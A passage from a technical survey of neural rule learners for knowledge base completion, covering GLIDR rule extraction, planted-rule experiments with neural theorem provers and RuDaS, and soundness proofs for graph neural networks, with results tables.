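The simplest way to extract a rule is to keep the relation with the largest weight in each slot. Johnson and colleagues also tried a method called top-p, which adds relations from the largest weight down until they hold a chosen share, p, of the slot's total, and joins them with "or". If the "no condition" option is among those added, the method leaves the slot empty. With weights of 0.7 on brother and 0.3 on sister, a p of 0.25 gives brother alone, and a p of 0.8 gives "brother or sister".

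Johnson and colleagues used a p of 0.25 in their main tests. If the method stops as soon as it reaches p, as top-p methods usually do, it adds a second relation only when the first has less than a quarter of the slot's weight. A written rule that joins two relations with "or" therefore omits more than half of that weight.

The niece rule whose aunt option can never apply shows how a blend can fall between two sensible rules. In full, it is:

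```
niece(x, u) ∧ (aunt(y, x) ∨ uncle(y, x)) ∧ brother(y, u) → niece(x, y)
```

Here ∨ means "or". If y is x's aunt or uncle, then x is y's niece or nephew, so the rule still has to establish that x is female. It does this by requiring x to be the niece of somebody else, u. But it also requires y to be u's brother, which rules out aunts and some uncles. If Carl is Ann's only sibling, Dina has no other aunt or uncle on that side who could be u, so the rule does not infer that she is Carl's niece.

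Johnson and colleagues point out that the rule would work without the brother condition. They suggest that the split between aunt and uncle stopped the network from learning that version. If each has half of the slot's weight, a real aunt or uncle gets a value of only 0.5 for that condition. GLIDR scores a rule by its weakest condition, so the whole rule can score at most 0.5.

To measure the overall effect, Johnson and colleagues trained GLIDR ten times on each of three datasets, with eight rules for every relation. These are the average scores in per cent:

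| Dataset | Hits@1, trained model | Hits@1, extracted rules | Hits@10, trained model | Hits@10, extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2 | 68.4 | 95.6 | 72.4 |
| UMLS | 87.8 | 71.2 | 95.2 | 87.0 |
| Kinship | 73.5 | 61.7 | 93.1 | 78.3 |

Performance fell most on Family, although its relations have the simplest definitions, perhaps because many of them come in male and female pairs that a slot can blend. The extracted rules also varied more between runs than the models did. On Family, the standard deviation of Hits@1 over the ten runs was 0.7 points for the models and 4.8 for the rules, so a model that is reliably good can still yield a good or bad list of rules depending on the run.

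The test isolates the effect of rounding quite well, because Johnson and colleagues ran the extracted rules through GLIDR's own network and kept each rule's importance weight from validation data. An ordinary Datalog program would have no such weights and would also lose ranking information. GLIDR's extracted rules still had a higher Hits@1 on UMLS and Kinship than the published figures for the trained Neural LP and DRUM models. Those figures are all for soft models, so they don't show how well the rules printed from Neural LP and DRUM would do by themselves.

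### Random rules with learned weights

If a model predicts by adding up many weighted rules, the weights may matter more than the rules' antecedents. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this on 42 tabular datasets in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* Each example in these datasets is a row of values, and a rule combines conditions on the columns, such as "age is under 30 and the person has never married".

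Researchers grew 30 decision trees by choosing the questions at random, which gave up to 960 rules, and trained only the weights of those rules. The resulting model had an average macro-F1 (the F1 averaged over the classes) of 72.2%. Four published rule learners that use gradient training scored between 57.9% and 67.0% on the same datasets, even though they learned which rules to use.

The choice of antecedents still matters. The random trees had the advantage of a very large number of rules. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared each published learner with a random rule set of the same size, and refitted the weights of both in the same way, the learned rules scored 5 to 14 points higher. Refitting also raised the score of RRL, the best of the four learners, by 4.4 points without changing any of its rules. So the published learners had found useful rules but weighted them badly.

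The random model is still a problem for anyone who reads rules to find out what a network has learned. Its rules are explicit, and each contributes to the score exactly as written, but their antecedents are random. Everything the model learned is in the weights, so a reader can't learn anything about the data from the antecedents alone.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on knowledge bases, where the antecedents probably matter more. A random chain of relations in FB15k-237 will rarely lead from one entity to another, and a rule that never fires has no effect, whatever its weight. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez saw this effect when they classified scientific papers in Cora, a citation network, with thousands of words as possible conditions. Accuracy was 45% to 52% with random rules and 71% to 73% with learned ones, depending on how they encoded the neighbouring papers. SLogic's gains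 over fixed rule scores show that weights matter in knowledge bases too.

### Equal scores, different logic

Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured whether models with similar ranking scores also respect the same rules. They selected the "hard" rules from a given set, meaning those that the known facts never contradict. They then added a model's predictions to the known facts one at a time and counted the contradictions each one created. For example, if a rule implies that x is z's brother and the model predicts that x is z's sister, that counts as a contradiction.

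On FB15k-237, the rule miner AnyBURL and CompGCN, a neural network that learns vectors for entities and relations, had almost the same MRR, 0.32 and 0.33. But AnyBURL's predictions averaged 1.1 contradictions per hard rule, while CompGCN's averaged 47.7. AnyBURL's rules would therefore describe CompGCN's predictions poorly.

A better ranking can even go with worse logic. On Family, CompGCN had an MRR of 0.912 and 426 contradictions per hard rule. UniKER, which combines rules with learned vectors, had an MRR of 0.874 and only 62.5 contradictions. The difference varied a great deal from rule to rule. In one run, CompGCN broke the following rule in 1,160 of the 4,626 cases that the facts could decide, while UniKER broke it in 35 of 3,158:

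```
brother(x, y) ∧ sister(y, z) → brother(x, z)
```

For the rule that a father's sister is an aunt, CompGCN did better, with 6 contradictions in 662 cases against UniKER's 27 in 1,013.

These counts show whether a model's predictions respect a given rule, not whether the model uses it. A model that made no predictions would have a perfect score. The choice of rules matters as well. Delplanque and colleagues took 509 rules for FB15k-237 from Neural LP, and the data contradicted some of them in every case that could be decided. Another, which makes any place that contains an area its administrative parent, failed in 88% of such cases. Rules like these don't count as hard, so they don't affect the figures above, but they are a reminder of how false a printed Neural LP rule can be. (The verdicts depend on an automatically generated list of relations that can't hold together, which may have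 errors of its own.)

Mashkova and Hoehndorf use "faithfulness" to mean scoring certain statements above undecided ones, and undecided ones above impossible ones. It can be tested without extracted rules. In their tests on a small knowledge base about pizzas, TransE had the highest MRR of the seven models, but in 61% of comparisons it scored an undecided statement no higher than an impossible one, which is worse than guessing. ComplEx did so in 45% of comparisons, although its MRR was less than half that of TransE.

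Part of the cause is that these models learn by contrasting known facts with randomly altered ones, and an altered fact may be undecided or impossible. Mashkova and Hoehndorf retrained three models with impossible statements as the only negative examples. The ordering improved in all 12 combinations of model and statement type, by between a negligible amount and 13 percentage points, but the MRR fell in half of them. In most combinations, the retrained models still misordered a certain, an undecided and an impossible statement more than 43% of the time.

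## Experiments with rules planted in the data

Real knowledge bases don't come with a list of correct rules. If a rule extracted from a network looks odd, the network may have learned the wrong thing, the extraction procedure may have distorted the rule, or the data may contain an odd pattern. Researchers can narrow down the cause by choosing a rule themselves, generating facts that obey it and training a network on those facts. They can then score the network's predictions and its extracted rules separately. De Jong and Sha (2019) did this with a rule learner called the neural theorem prover in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*. The prover predicted missing facts fairly well even in settings where it almost never recovered the planted rule.

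### How a neural theorem prover works

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, based the model on backward chaining, the method the programming language Prolog uses to answer queries. Backward chaining starts from the fact to be proved and looks for a recorded fact that matches it or a rule that concludes it. If it uses a rule, it must prove each of the rule's conditions in the same way.

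Prolog needs exact matches, so it can't use facts about "grandfather" to answer a query about "grandpa". The neural theorem prover gives every relation and entity a vector and lets any two relations, or any two entities, match to some degree. A match scores e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between the two vectors. Identical vectors score 1, vectors 0.1 apart score 0.90, and vectors 1 apart score 0.37.

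Rules consist of vectors too. The user supplies a template, such as

```
A(x, y) ∧ B(y, z) → C(x, z)
```

and chooses how many rules of this shape the model has. Each rule has its own vectors for the slots A, B and C. They start at random positions, and training moves them towards the vectors of actual relations.

Suppose C ends up 0.1 from uncle, A 0.2 from brother and B 0.05 from mother. To prove uncle(carl, dina), the model matches uncle with C, which scores 0.90. It then matches the fact brother(carl, ann) with the first condition, which scores 0.82, and mother(ann, dina) with the second, which scores 0.95. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, so this one scores 0.82. The model tries every proof up to a fixed depth and gives the fact the score of the best one. It doesn't add the scores of different paths, so it avoids the path counting that complicates Neural LP's rules.

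Replacing each slot with its nearest relation gives a readable rule, here the mother's-brother rule. The rule's confidence is the score of its worst-fitting slot, again 0.82. No proof that matches the slots with recorded relations can score higher, because each slot's nearest relation is its best match. The confidence therefore measures how well the relation names fit the vectors, not how often the rule is right.

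Soft matching can also take a model beyond its printed rules. Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, built a faster version that follows only the most promising matches. They print its explanation of why the Congo is part of Africa:

```
rule   instance_hyponym(y, x) → part_of(x, y)
fact   instance_hyponym(african_country, congo)
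```

The fact means that the Congo is an instance of "African country". Applied strictly, the rule concludes that the Congo is part of "African country". The model concluded that the Congo is part of Africa, with a score of 0.787, because its vectors for "Africa" and "African country" were close together. A Datalog program with the same rule and fact would not give this answer.

The first evidence that the prover learns the right rules came from Countries, a dataset of 244 countries with their neighbours and regions. Rocktäschel and Riedel deleted facts to create three tasks, each solvable with a particular rule. In the easiest, the model has to infer a country's region from its subregion. They report that the model recovered all three rules, with confidences of 0.90, 0.63 and 0.32. But they print only one rule per task, so we can't tell how often training finds it, and the results varied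 a great deal. On the hardest task, the basic model's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. One of the rules that Minervini and colleagues print for Countries implies that France is a neighbour of Europe because it borders Germany.

Minervini and colleagues also found that an incorrect evaluation function had inflated some of the 2017 results. When they recalculated the basic model's MRR, it fell from 0.60 to 0.35 on Kinship and from 0.88 to 0.80 on UMLS.

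### Good predictions without the planted rule

De Jong and Sha generated small datasets with five relations. In some datasets these linked two entities, and in others they were properties of one entity, such as has_brother(emily). Each fact was true or false at random, except that the consequent of the planted rule was always true where its antecedent held. They illustrate the idea with this rule:

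```
has_brother(x) → has_sibling(x)
```

Each setting had 50 training runs, and each run started with three random rules built from the correct template. Recall is the share of planted rules that appear among the three rules after training, when each slot is read as its nearest relation.

To test prediction, de Jong and Sha hid some of the facts that follow from the planted rule and compared the scores of these hidden facts with those of false facts. ROC-AUC is the probability that a true fact scores higher than a false one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns of the table show the results after they changed the training method.

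| Conditions in planted rule | Entities per relation | Recall | ROC-AUC | Recall, new training | ROC-AUC, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | two | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | one | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | two | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | one | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

When the rule had one condition, the original model found it about half the time. When the rule had two or three, the model found it in at most 4% of runs, although its predictions were still much better than guessing. More data mainly improved the predictions. When de Jong and Sha increased the number of entities from 50 to 800, ROC-AUC for two-condition rules rose from 0.71 to 0.81, while recall rose from 0 to 0.02.

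Small differences in recall don't mean much with 50 runs. The simplest setting, in the first row, appears several times in the paper, and its recall ranges from 0.42 to 0.62. But the drop to almost zero with a second condition is far too large to be chance.

The model can predict without a rule by moving the vectors of two relations close together. If the vectors of has_brother and has_sibling are close, the recorded fact has_brother(emily) almost matches has_sibling(emily), and the proof takes one step.

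Direct matches like this could account for the prediction scores. Suppose a planted rule has two conditions, and each property holds for half of the entities. If the consequent is false for an entity, the two conditions can't both hold, which leaves three equally likely cases: only the first holds, only the second holds, or neither does. If the model ignores the second condition and matches the consequent directly with the first, a hidden true fact outscores two thirds of the false ones and ties with the rest. This gives a ROC-AUC of 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83. The measured value was 0.81. For relations between two entities, which held for a quarter of the pairs, the same calculation gives 0.90, and the measured value was 0.89.

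It was harder to score well on the ranking measure, MRR. With two conditions on one entity, the original model's MRR was 0.04, compared with 0.27 after the change in training, so anyone looking at MRR would have noticed a problem. With one condition, the two figures were 0.27 and 0.29, so the failure to learn the rule in half the runs had little effect on MRR.

When the planted rule has a single condition, a direct match answers these test questions just as well as the rule does. But the match is symmetric, so if has_brother is close enough to has_sibling to prove it, has_sibling also proves has_brother, which is wrong for anyone who has only sisters. The test couldn't detect this mistake because all the hidden facts were consequents of the planted rule.

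### Why training misses the rule

For each true fact in the training data, the model hides it, finds its best proof from the other facts, and moves only the two vectors in that proof's weakest match closer together. Suppose the direct match between has_sibling and has_brother starts with a score of 0.4 and the proof through the rule starts with 0.3. Training then strengthens the direct match, which makes it even more likely to score highest next time. The rule's slots stay where they are, not particularly close to any relation.

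Success depended on the random starting positions, as this explanation predicts. For one-condition rules, the standard deviation of recall across different starts on the same data was 0.39, not far below the 0.5 of a fair coin toss scored as 0 or 1. Individual runs tended to end with either near-perfect confidence in the rule or almost none.

De Jong and Sha also compared the scores of the planted rule and the direct match at the end of training. For one-condition rules about single entities, the correlation was −0.85, so the direct match usually scored low in runs where the rule scored high. This fits the idea that the two compete, but a correlation between final scores doesn't show which came first.

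In a further test, de Jong and Sha initialised the model randomly, then found the rule whose slots were nearest to the planted relations and moved those slots closer. For rules with one condition, reducing the distance by a quarter raised recall from 0.42 to 0.96. For rules with two, the same change raised it from 0 to 0.40, and halving the distance raised it to 0.90. So the model can represent a two-condition rule and will usually keep it if it starts close enough, but it does not reliably reach the rule from a random start.

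Starting with more rules is not much help. With 50 rules instead of three, recall for two-condition rules was still only 0.06.

*Logical Rule Induction and Theory Learning Using Neural Theorem Proving* (Campero, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) had reported similar behaviour in a related model that works forwards from facts to conclusions. Campero and colleagues gave the model 18 small tasks with known solutions, such as defining "grandparent" or "even number". It solved 14 of them from every random start but never solved two others, including finding the points in a network with at least two outgoing links. The researchers suggest that the model gets stuck on these two unless it starts very close to the correct rules. Another rule learner, ∂ILP, which assigns weights to complete candidate rules, solved both in about 95% of runs.

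To fix this, De Jong and Sha made two changes so that training updates more than the best proof of each fact. The first updates the two best proofs. The second updates the best proof of each kind, so that a proof through a rule gets trained even when a direct match scores higher. For two-condition rules about single entities, either change alone raised recall only to 0.14, but together they raised it to 0.92. For three-condition rules, the combination reached 0.38, or 0.64 when it updated the three best proofs instead of two.

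The results for one-condition rules between two entities show most clearly why rules shouldn't be judged by predictions. From one training method to the other, recall rose from 0.58 to 0.97, while ROC-AUC fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96. Choosing the method with the higher prediction score would have meant choosing the one that missed the rule in two runs out of five.

Even the improved method performed poorly when the data contained more than one rule. With two planted rules of two conditions each, recall fell to 0.47, although ROC-AUC was still 0.93. Recall was also low for rules with exceptions, at 0.34 for a single two-condition rule whose consequent followed from the antecedent only 70% of the time. Most real-world rules have exceptions, and a knowledge base normally contains many more than two rules.

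In other respects these experiments were easier than real use. The data had only five relations, and the model had a template of the right shape. On a real knowledge base, nobody knows how many conditions the right rules have or how their variables connect.

However, none of the planted rules was a chain rule. Every condition was about the same entity, or the same pair of entities, as the conclusion. This makes direct matching unusually easy, since has_brother(emily) and has_sibling(emily) differ only in the relation. For a chain rule, matching uncle(carl, dina) directly with brother(carl, ann) would also require the model to treat Dina and Ann as similar. The model probably relies less on direct matching for chain rules, so the recall figures may not apply to them.

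### RuDaS: scoring rules by what they derive

*RuDaS* (Cornelio and Thost, 2019) tested a wider range of rules. Its program generates random Datalog rules and facts that follow from them, then deletes some facts and adds irrelevant ones. The paper's 196 published datasets fall into groups that average from 70 to 650 facts per dataset, and each dataset has between 2 and 12 rules. The rules have at most two conditions, but the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of the next.

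De Jong and Sha looked for the planted rule itself in the model's list. That is too strict if a system expresses the same logic in different words. RuDaS applies the planted rules and the learned rules to a fresh set of facts and compares what they derive:

```
H-score = facts that both sets derive / facts that at least one set derives
```

If the planted rules derive 10 facts, and the learned rules derive 8 of these plus 12 others, the H-score is 8/22, or 0.36. A perfect score means that the two sets of rules derive the same facts from the dataset used. Faithfulness is similar, but it compares the learned rules with the model instead of the planted rules, and on every possible dataset instead of one.

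Ordinary accuracy would be useless here, because nearly all possible facts are false and almost any set of rules would score well just by not deriving them. Neural LP's rules, for example, had an accuracy of 98% but an H-score of 0.10.

Cornelio and Thost compared two neural systems with two that search for rules directly, FOIL and AMIE+. FOIL, from 1990, treats every unrecorded fact as false. AMIE+ is a faster version of the rule miner AMIE. The first three columns of figures below are averages over 120 datasets with missing and irrelevant facts. The last two come from a separate comparison of clean and noisy data, with 48 datasets in each group.

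| System | H-score | Precision | Recall | H-score, complete data | H-score, incomplete and noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| AMIE+ | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Neural LP | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Neural theorem prover | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Here precision and recall are measured over derived facts, not rules. The theorem prover's rules derived 39% of the correct facts, but nine out of ten facts they derived were wrong.

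Cornelio and Thost describe both neural systems as robust to noise. Noise didn't lower the systems' scores, but those scores were already very low on complete, clean data. AMIE+ was just as stable and scored more than three times as high. Even FOIL, whose scores dropped badly when facts were missing, did slightly better than the neural systems on the noisiest data. This comparison therefore doesn't support preferring a neural rule learner for its tolerance of noise.

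Neural LP is at a disadvantage in this test because it can express only chain rules. Many RuDaS rules have other shapes, so it could not have recovered them however well it learned. The theorem prover came last even though Cornelio and Thost gave it all the templates it needed.

The experiments tested only the extracted rules and didn't measure the networks' own predictions. A low score could therefore mean that a network learned the wrong rules, or that it learned something useful that the extracted rules left out. The second explanation is a serious possibility for Neural LP, because its extracted rules account for few of its predictions on real data.

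### Newer rule learners

Later systems recover planted rules better, although their tests often resemble a knowledge base less. The learner in *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) selects separately for each possible condition whether a rule includes it, its negation or neither. Sharifi and colleagues tested it on ten small tasks with known solutions, similar to those that Campero and colleagues used. ANDRE's rules and those of DFORL, a learner from 2024, were completely correct on all ten, while Neural LP's were completely correct on three.

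They then planted rules in data where every example is a row of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each possible condition, with a label of true or false. The most complex rule in the first group was

```
(b1 ∧ ¬b9) ∨ (¬b2 ∧ b8) ∨ (b3 ∧ ¬b5 ∧ b7)
```

where ¬ means "not". In a second group of tests, with similar rules, Sharifi and colleagues flipped between 5% and 45% of the labels. ANDRE recovered the planted rule in 9 of 14 noisy settings. DFORL did much worse, and on the most complex noisy rules its average accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.75 for ANDRE.

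ANDRE deals with bad starting points by training several times and keeping the most accurate result. This is sensible, but de Jong and Sha's results show that accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model has found the rule. The task is also simpler than finding a chain rule in a knowledge base, because the values of the conditions are already worked out for each example. The learner doesn't have to find Ann as the link between Carl and Dina. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that having to work out these values first may limit the method on large knowledge graphs.

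*What Comes Next and Why* (2026) plants 20 rules in each dataset of event sequences. In each rule, certain earlier events lead to a particular later one. The learner, RULES, produced rules that closely resembled planted ones, but it missed some and often replaced a long antecedent with a shorter one. A shortened rule can look convincing because everything in it is relevant, but it applies in cases where the full rule would not. Recovery depended mainly on how reliably the planted consequent followed its antecedent, while random extra events did little harm. De Jong and Sha had found the same sensitivity to exceptions.

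The experiment also included a version of RULES with the planted antecedents built in. This version is a useful standard for predictions because it shows how well the model could do if it started with the right conditions.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that current learners can recover planted chain rules from a large, incomplete knowledge base. Johnson and colleagues evaluated GLIDR on the usual benchmarks, which have no planted rules to compare with its output.

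Known rules can also be used to test language models. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) gave large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering, the rules of an artificial world and a question to answer, and asked them to list all the rules they had used. The listed rules were often correct, but the models tended to leave out others that applied, especially when the reasoning had to go beyond the direct path between the two entities. The list is part of the model's answer and isn't read from its weights, so a right answer with the wrong rules may mean that the model took a shortcut, or that it used the right rules and reported them badly.

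### Recovering a rule and using it

A neural theorem prover can contain the planted rule without using it. Suppose the rule has_brother(x) → has_sibling(x) has a confidence of 0.90, but the direct match between the two relations scores 0.95. The direct match then gives the best proof of has_sibling(emily) from has_brother(emily). Deleting the rule would not change the score, but de Jong and Sha's measure would count the rule as recovered.

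Their −0.85 correlation suggests this is uncommon for one-condition rules, because a strong rule usually came with a weak direct match. They don't give a similar figure for longer rules. In Neural LP, a planted rule could also rank first in the printed list but account for few of the predictions.

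## Testing candidate rules against graph neural networks

Neural LP has a weight for each relation in each condition, so a reader can work out its rules from the weights. Graph neural networks, which are among the most popular models for predicting missing facts, have no such weights. Researchers at Oxford therefore start with a candidate rule and try to prove from the network's weights that the rule is sound, meaning that the network's predictions conform to it on every possible set of facts.

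### How a graph neural network computes

A graph neural network treats the knowledge base as a graph, in which a fact such as brother(carl, ann) is a link from Carl to Ann. Each entity has a vector that initially records its known properties. Ann's has a 1 in the position for "parent" if the knowledge base contains parent(ann), and a 0 otherwise. Each layer of the network then computes new vectors from the old ones, a process called message passing:

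```
new vector of x = activation( b + A × (old vector of x)
                  + sum over relations r of  B_r × aggregate(old vectors of all y with r(x, y)) )
```

Training sets the matrices A and B_r and the vector b. The aggregate step combines the neighbours' vectors by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest value in each position. The activation is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. After two layers, Carl's vector depends on everything within two links of him. The network predicts a property if the number in that property's position is at least the threshold β.

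No single weight in this calculation stands for an antecedent. A condition two links away affects the output through one matrix in the first layer and another in the second, and each number passed between the layers can mix dozens of relations and properties. A number might be large because Carl's sister is a parent or because he has three friends. Multiplying out the weights, as one does for Neural LP, doesn't work either, because the ReLU between the layers is nonlinear.

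The formula gives properties of single entities, but knowledge base completion needs relations between two. One solution is to give the pair (Carl, Dina) its own point in the graph and treat "uncle" as a property of the pair. However, only pairs that appear together in some fact get a point, so the network can't infer uncle(carl, dina) from brother(carl, ann) and mother(ann, dina) alone.

### Checking a rule on the smallest dataset

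A network is monotonic if adding facts never removes a prediction, and this property makes soundness easy to check. With sum or max aggregation, a network is monotonic if A and B_r contain no negative numbers and the activation function never decreases as its input increases.

Take a network with one layer, in which uncle(x) means that x is somebody's uncle:

```
score of uncle(x) = 0.7 × (number of y with brother(x, y) and parent(y))        β = 0.5
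```

The candidate rule is brother(x, y) ∧ parent(y) → uncle(x). The check has three steps.

1. Replace the variables with names to get the smallest dataset that satisfies the antecedent: brother(carl, ann) and parent(ann).
2. Run the network on it. Carl scores 0.7, so the network predicts uncle(carl).
3. Repeat with both variables standing for the same person: brother(carl, carl) and parent(carl). This is nonsense as family history, but soundness covers every dataset. Carl scores 0.7 again.

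Every dataset that satisfies the antecedent contains a copy of one of these two, perhaps with different names. The network's scores don't depend on names, and extra facts can't lower them, so the two runs show that the network makes the prediction on all of these infinitely many datasets. If either run had failed, its dataset would have been a counterexample.

If the weight were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the rule would fail because one sibling with children wouldn't be enough. A rule that requires two different siblings with children, like the counting rules for DRUM, would score 0.8 and pass.

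*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* proves that for any monotonic network with sum or max aggregation, there is a finite set of rules like these that, applied once, gives exactly the same results. As with DRUM, the rules only have to count up to a fixed number, even though a sum can grow without limit. The paper also gives a procedure for computing the rules, but only as a starting point for practical methods.

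Each check takes little computation, but there may be very many candidates. FB15k-237 v1 has 162,000 possible rules with just one condition, and the researchers didn't attempt to check those with two.

### Ordinary networks had no sound rules

Ordinary training allows negative weights. Suppose the toy network also subtracts 0.3 for each of Carl's friends. One friend lowers his score from 0.7 to 0.4, and the prediction disappears. If the positive weight were 7 instead of 0.7, it would take 22 friends. No rule that concludes uncle(x) can be sound for this network, because we can take any dataset that satisfies the rule's antecedent and add friends until the score falls below β.

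*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* extends this argument to networks with several layers. The method searches for a chain of relations along which an entity's influence on the output is negative. If one exists, attaching enough copies of that entity to the far end of the chain removes the prediction, so no Datalog rule is sound for that output.

The researchers applied this test to R-GCN, a common baseline for knowledge graphs, with two layers and sum aggregation. They planted simple rules in FB15k-237 and WN18RR by adding the rules' conclusions to the data. Some rules had the hierarchy pattern, R(x, y) → S(x, y), and others the symmetry pattern, R(x, y) → R(y, x). In the "many conclusions" datasets, they added far more of these facts to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. For each dataset, they trained ten networks in the ordinary way and ten with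 every negative weight reset to zero after each training step. The table gives averages as percentages.

| Data and planted pattern | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Planted rules sound, ordinary | Planted rules sound, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 98.9 | 98.8 | 0 | 100 |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 99.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| WN18RR, hierarchy, many conclusions | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0 | 98 |
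| FB15k-237, hierarchy | 92.2 | 97.5 | 0 | 54 |
| FB15k-237, symmetry | 94.0 | 98.1 | 0 | 91 |
| FB15k-237, hierarchy, many conclusions | 98.9 | 99.7 | 0 | 52 |

The ordinary networks had no sound Datalog rules, planted or otherwise, even when they were more than 99% accurate, so any guaranteed list of Datalog rules for them must be empty. They may still have followed the planted rules on normal data. The proof only shows that some number of extra neighbours would break any rule, and that number could be larger than in any real knowledge base.

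Accuracy was also a poor indicator of soundness among the networks without negative weights. In the last row, they were 99.7% accurate, but only about half of the planted rules were sound.

### What sound rules cost

Removing negative weights cost almost nothing in these tests because the planted rules were themselves monotonic. Some real patterns aren't. For example, the company that someone works for is also their ultimate employer, unless another company owns it:

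```
works_for(x, y) ∧ ¬owned_by(y, z) → ultimate_employer(x, y)
```

Recording an owner should remove the conclusion, which a monotonic network can't do.

When the researchers planted both hierarchy rules and rules like this in WN18RR, ordinary networks were 89.0% accurate and had no sound rules. Networks without negative weights were 66.9% accurate, but 52% of the planted hierarchy rules were sound for them.

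The researchers also tried a compromise. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights, positive or negative, to zero until a chosen share of the outputs was monotonic. An output can be monotonic even with some negative weights, since two in a row can cancel. When more than half of the outputs had to be monotonic, accuracy was 69.6% and 30% of the hierarchy rules were sound. The compromise gave up most of the accuracy for fewer sound rules, so it was a poor trade-off on this dataset.

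### Scoring any two entities

Morris and colleagues removed the restriction to pairs that already share a fact. In their 2025 networks, message passing produces a vector for each entity, and a scoring function combines two entities' vectors into a score for a relation between them. For example, RESCAL multiplies the vector of x by a matrix for the relation and then by the vector of z. If the matrix has no negative entries, the model stays monotonic and the same kind of soundness check works. TransE can't be adapted this way because it subtracts one entity's vector from the other's.

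With RESCAL, the restriction lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 88.6% on WN18RR with planted hierarchy rules, 60% of which were sound. On FB15k-237 v1 it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 91.0%, but that comparison probably overstates the monotonic network's advantage. The ordinary network ranked facts very well on the validation data but accepted nearly everything in the test, true or false, so its threshold seems to have been badly chosen.

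These experiments also show that the number of sound rules is a bad measure of quality, because a network that predicts nearly everything satisfies nearly every rule. With a scoring function called NAM, an average of 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on NELL-995 v1 were sound. The networks accepted every true fact in the test, but only 52% of the facts they accepted were true.

The scoring function can also make a network follow false rules. DistMult gives R(x, z) and R(z, x) the same score, so a network that uses it and predicts that Carl is Dina's uncle must also predict that Dina is Carl's uncle.

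Chain rules have a deeper problem. Suppose the knowledge base contains two unrelated families and nothing else:

```
brother(carl, ann), mother(ann, dina)
brother(ed, flo),   mother(flo, gus)
```

In these experiments every entity starts with the same vector. Dina and Gus have identical surroundings, so they end up with the same vector, and uncle(carl, gus) gets the same score as uncle(carl, dina). If the mother's-brother rule is sound for the network, the network must also predict that Carl is the uncle of Gus, who is unrelated to him.

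Morris and colleagues prove a general version of this for max aggregation. A chain rule can be sound only if it follows from another sound rule whose conditions on x and z have no variables in common. One possibility is:

```
brother(x, u) ∧ mother(v, z) → uncle(x, z)
```

This makes every brother the uncle of everyone who has a mother. A network of this kind therefore can't satisfy the correct uncle rule without also satisfying this absurd one. A researcher who checked only the correct rule would get a valid proof but would miss that the network also satisfies the absurd rule.

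### Averaging over neighbours

The original R-GCN averages over neighbours, whereas the 2024 proofs cover a version that sums over them. In 2025, Morris and Horrocks found that averaging isn't monotonic even without negative weights. Suppose a network predicts that Carl is an uncle if at least half of the people he is a brother to are parents. If his only sibling is Ann, who has children, the network predicts that he is an uncle. If two childless siblings are then added to the knowledge base, the average falls from 1 to a third and the prediction disappears. First-order logic, which is much more expressive than Datalog, can't express "at least half", so even first-order rules can't exactly match the predictions of some of these networks.

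The same dilution severely limits which monotonic rules can be sound. Suppose brother(x, y) ∧ parent(y) → uncle(x) is sound for some averaging network. The rule must hold however many childless siblings we add, and adding them brings the average arbitrarily close to 0. The network must then predict uncle(x) for anyone who is a brother, so the simpler rule brother(x, y) → uncle(x) is also sound. Morris and Horrocks prove that every sound rule in a broad monotonic class reduces in this way to rules about x's own properties and the kinds of link it has. When a rule predicts a relation, each condition must be about the same ordered pair as the conclusion, which excludes chain rules and even symmetry.

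This limit was clear on WN18RR with planted symmetry rules. Networks with averaging and no negative weights were 100% accurate but had only 0.4 sound rules of this simple kind on average. The corresponding networks with sum aggregation were also 100% accurate, and every planted rule was sound for them.

To explain a single prediction, Morris and Horrocks allow rules that also limit the number of neighbours. For example, x is an uncle if he is a brother to exactly one person and that person is a parent. The limit prevents dilution by additional neighbours. They prove that one can always build a sound rule for a prediction by describing everything within reach of the entity and limiting the number of neighbours for each kind of link.

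They tested this on LUBM, a synthetic university dataset, where the networks predict whether something is, for example, a course, a student or a professor. Rules that describe an entity's whole neighbourhood had 25 conditions on average. To get shorter ones, the procedure first tries a rule that lists only the entity's recorded properties, then one that adds the kinds of link it has. Across five trained networks, these simpler rules explained all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions on average, and the procedure used the full description for the rest. The average length fell to 11 conditions, although a few very long rules raise that average, including one with 1,914 conditions that explains why something is a department.

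Because these rules are sound, they can reveal mistakes behind correct answers. A network correctly classified one person as an assistant professor, but the rule that explained this answer was that anyone who advises a student is an assistant professor. Another sound rule from these experiments says that every adviser is an associate professor. At least one of the two rules is wrong about any adviser who holds only one rank. The rules with no conditions are worse. They include the rule that everything is a publication and another that everything is an undergraduate student. On FB15k-237 v1, the networks had an average of 29 such rules, including one that any two linked entities are siblings.

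### Rules chosen by agreement

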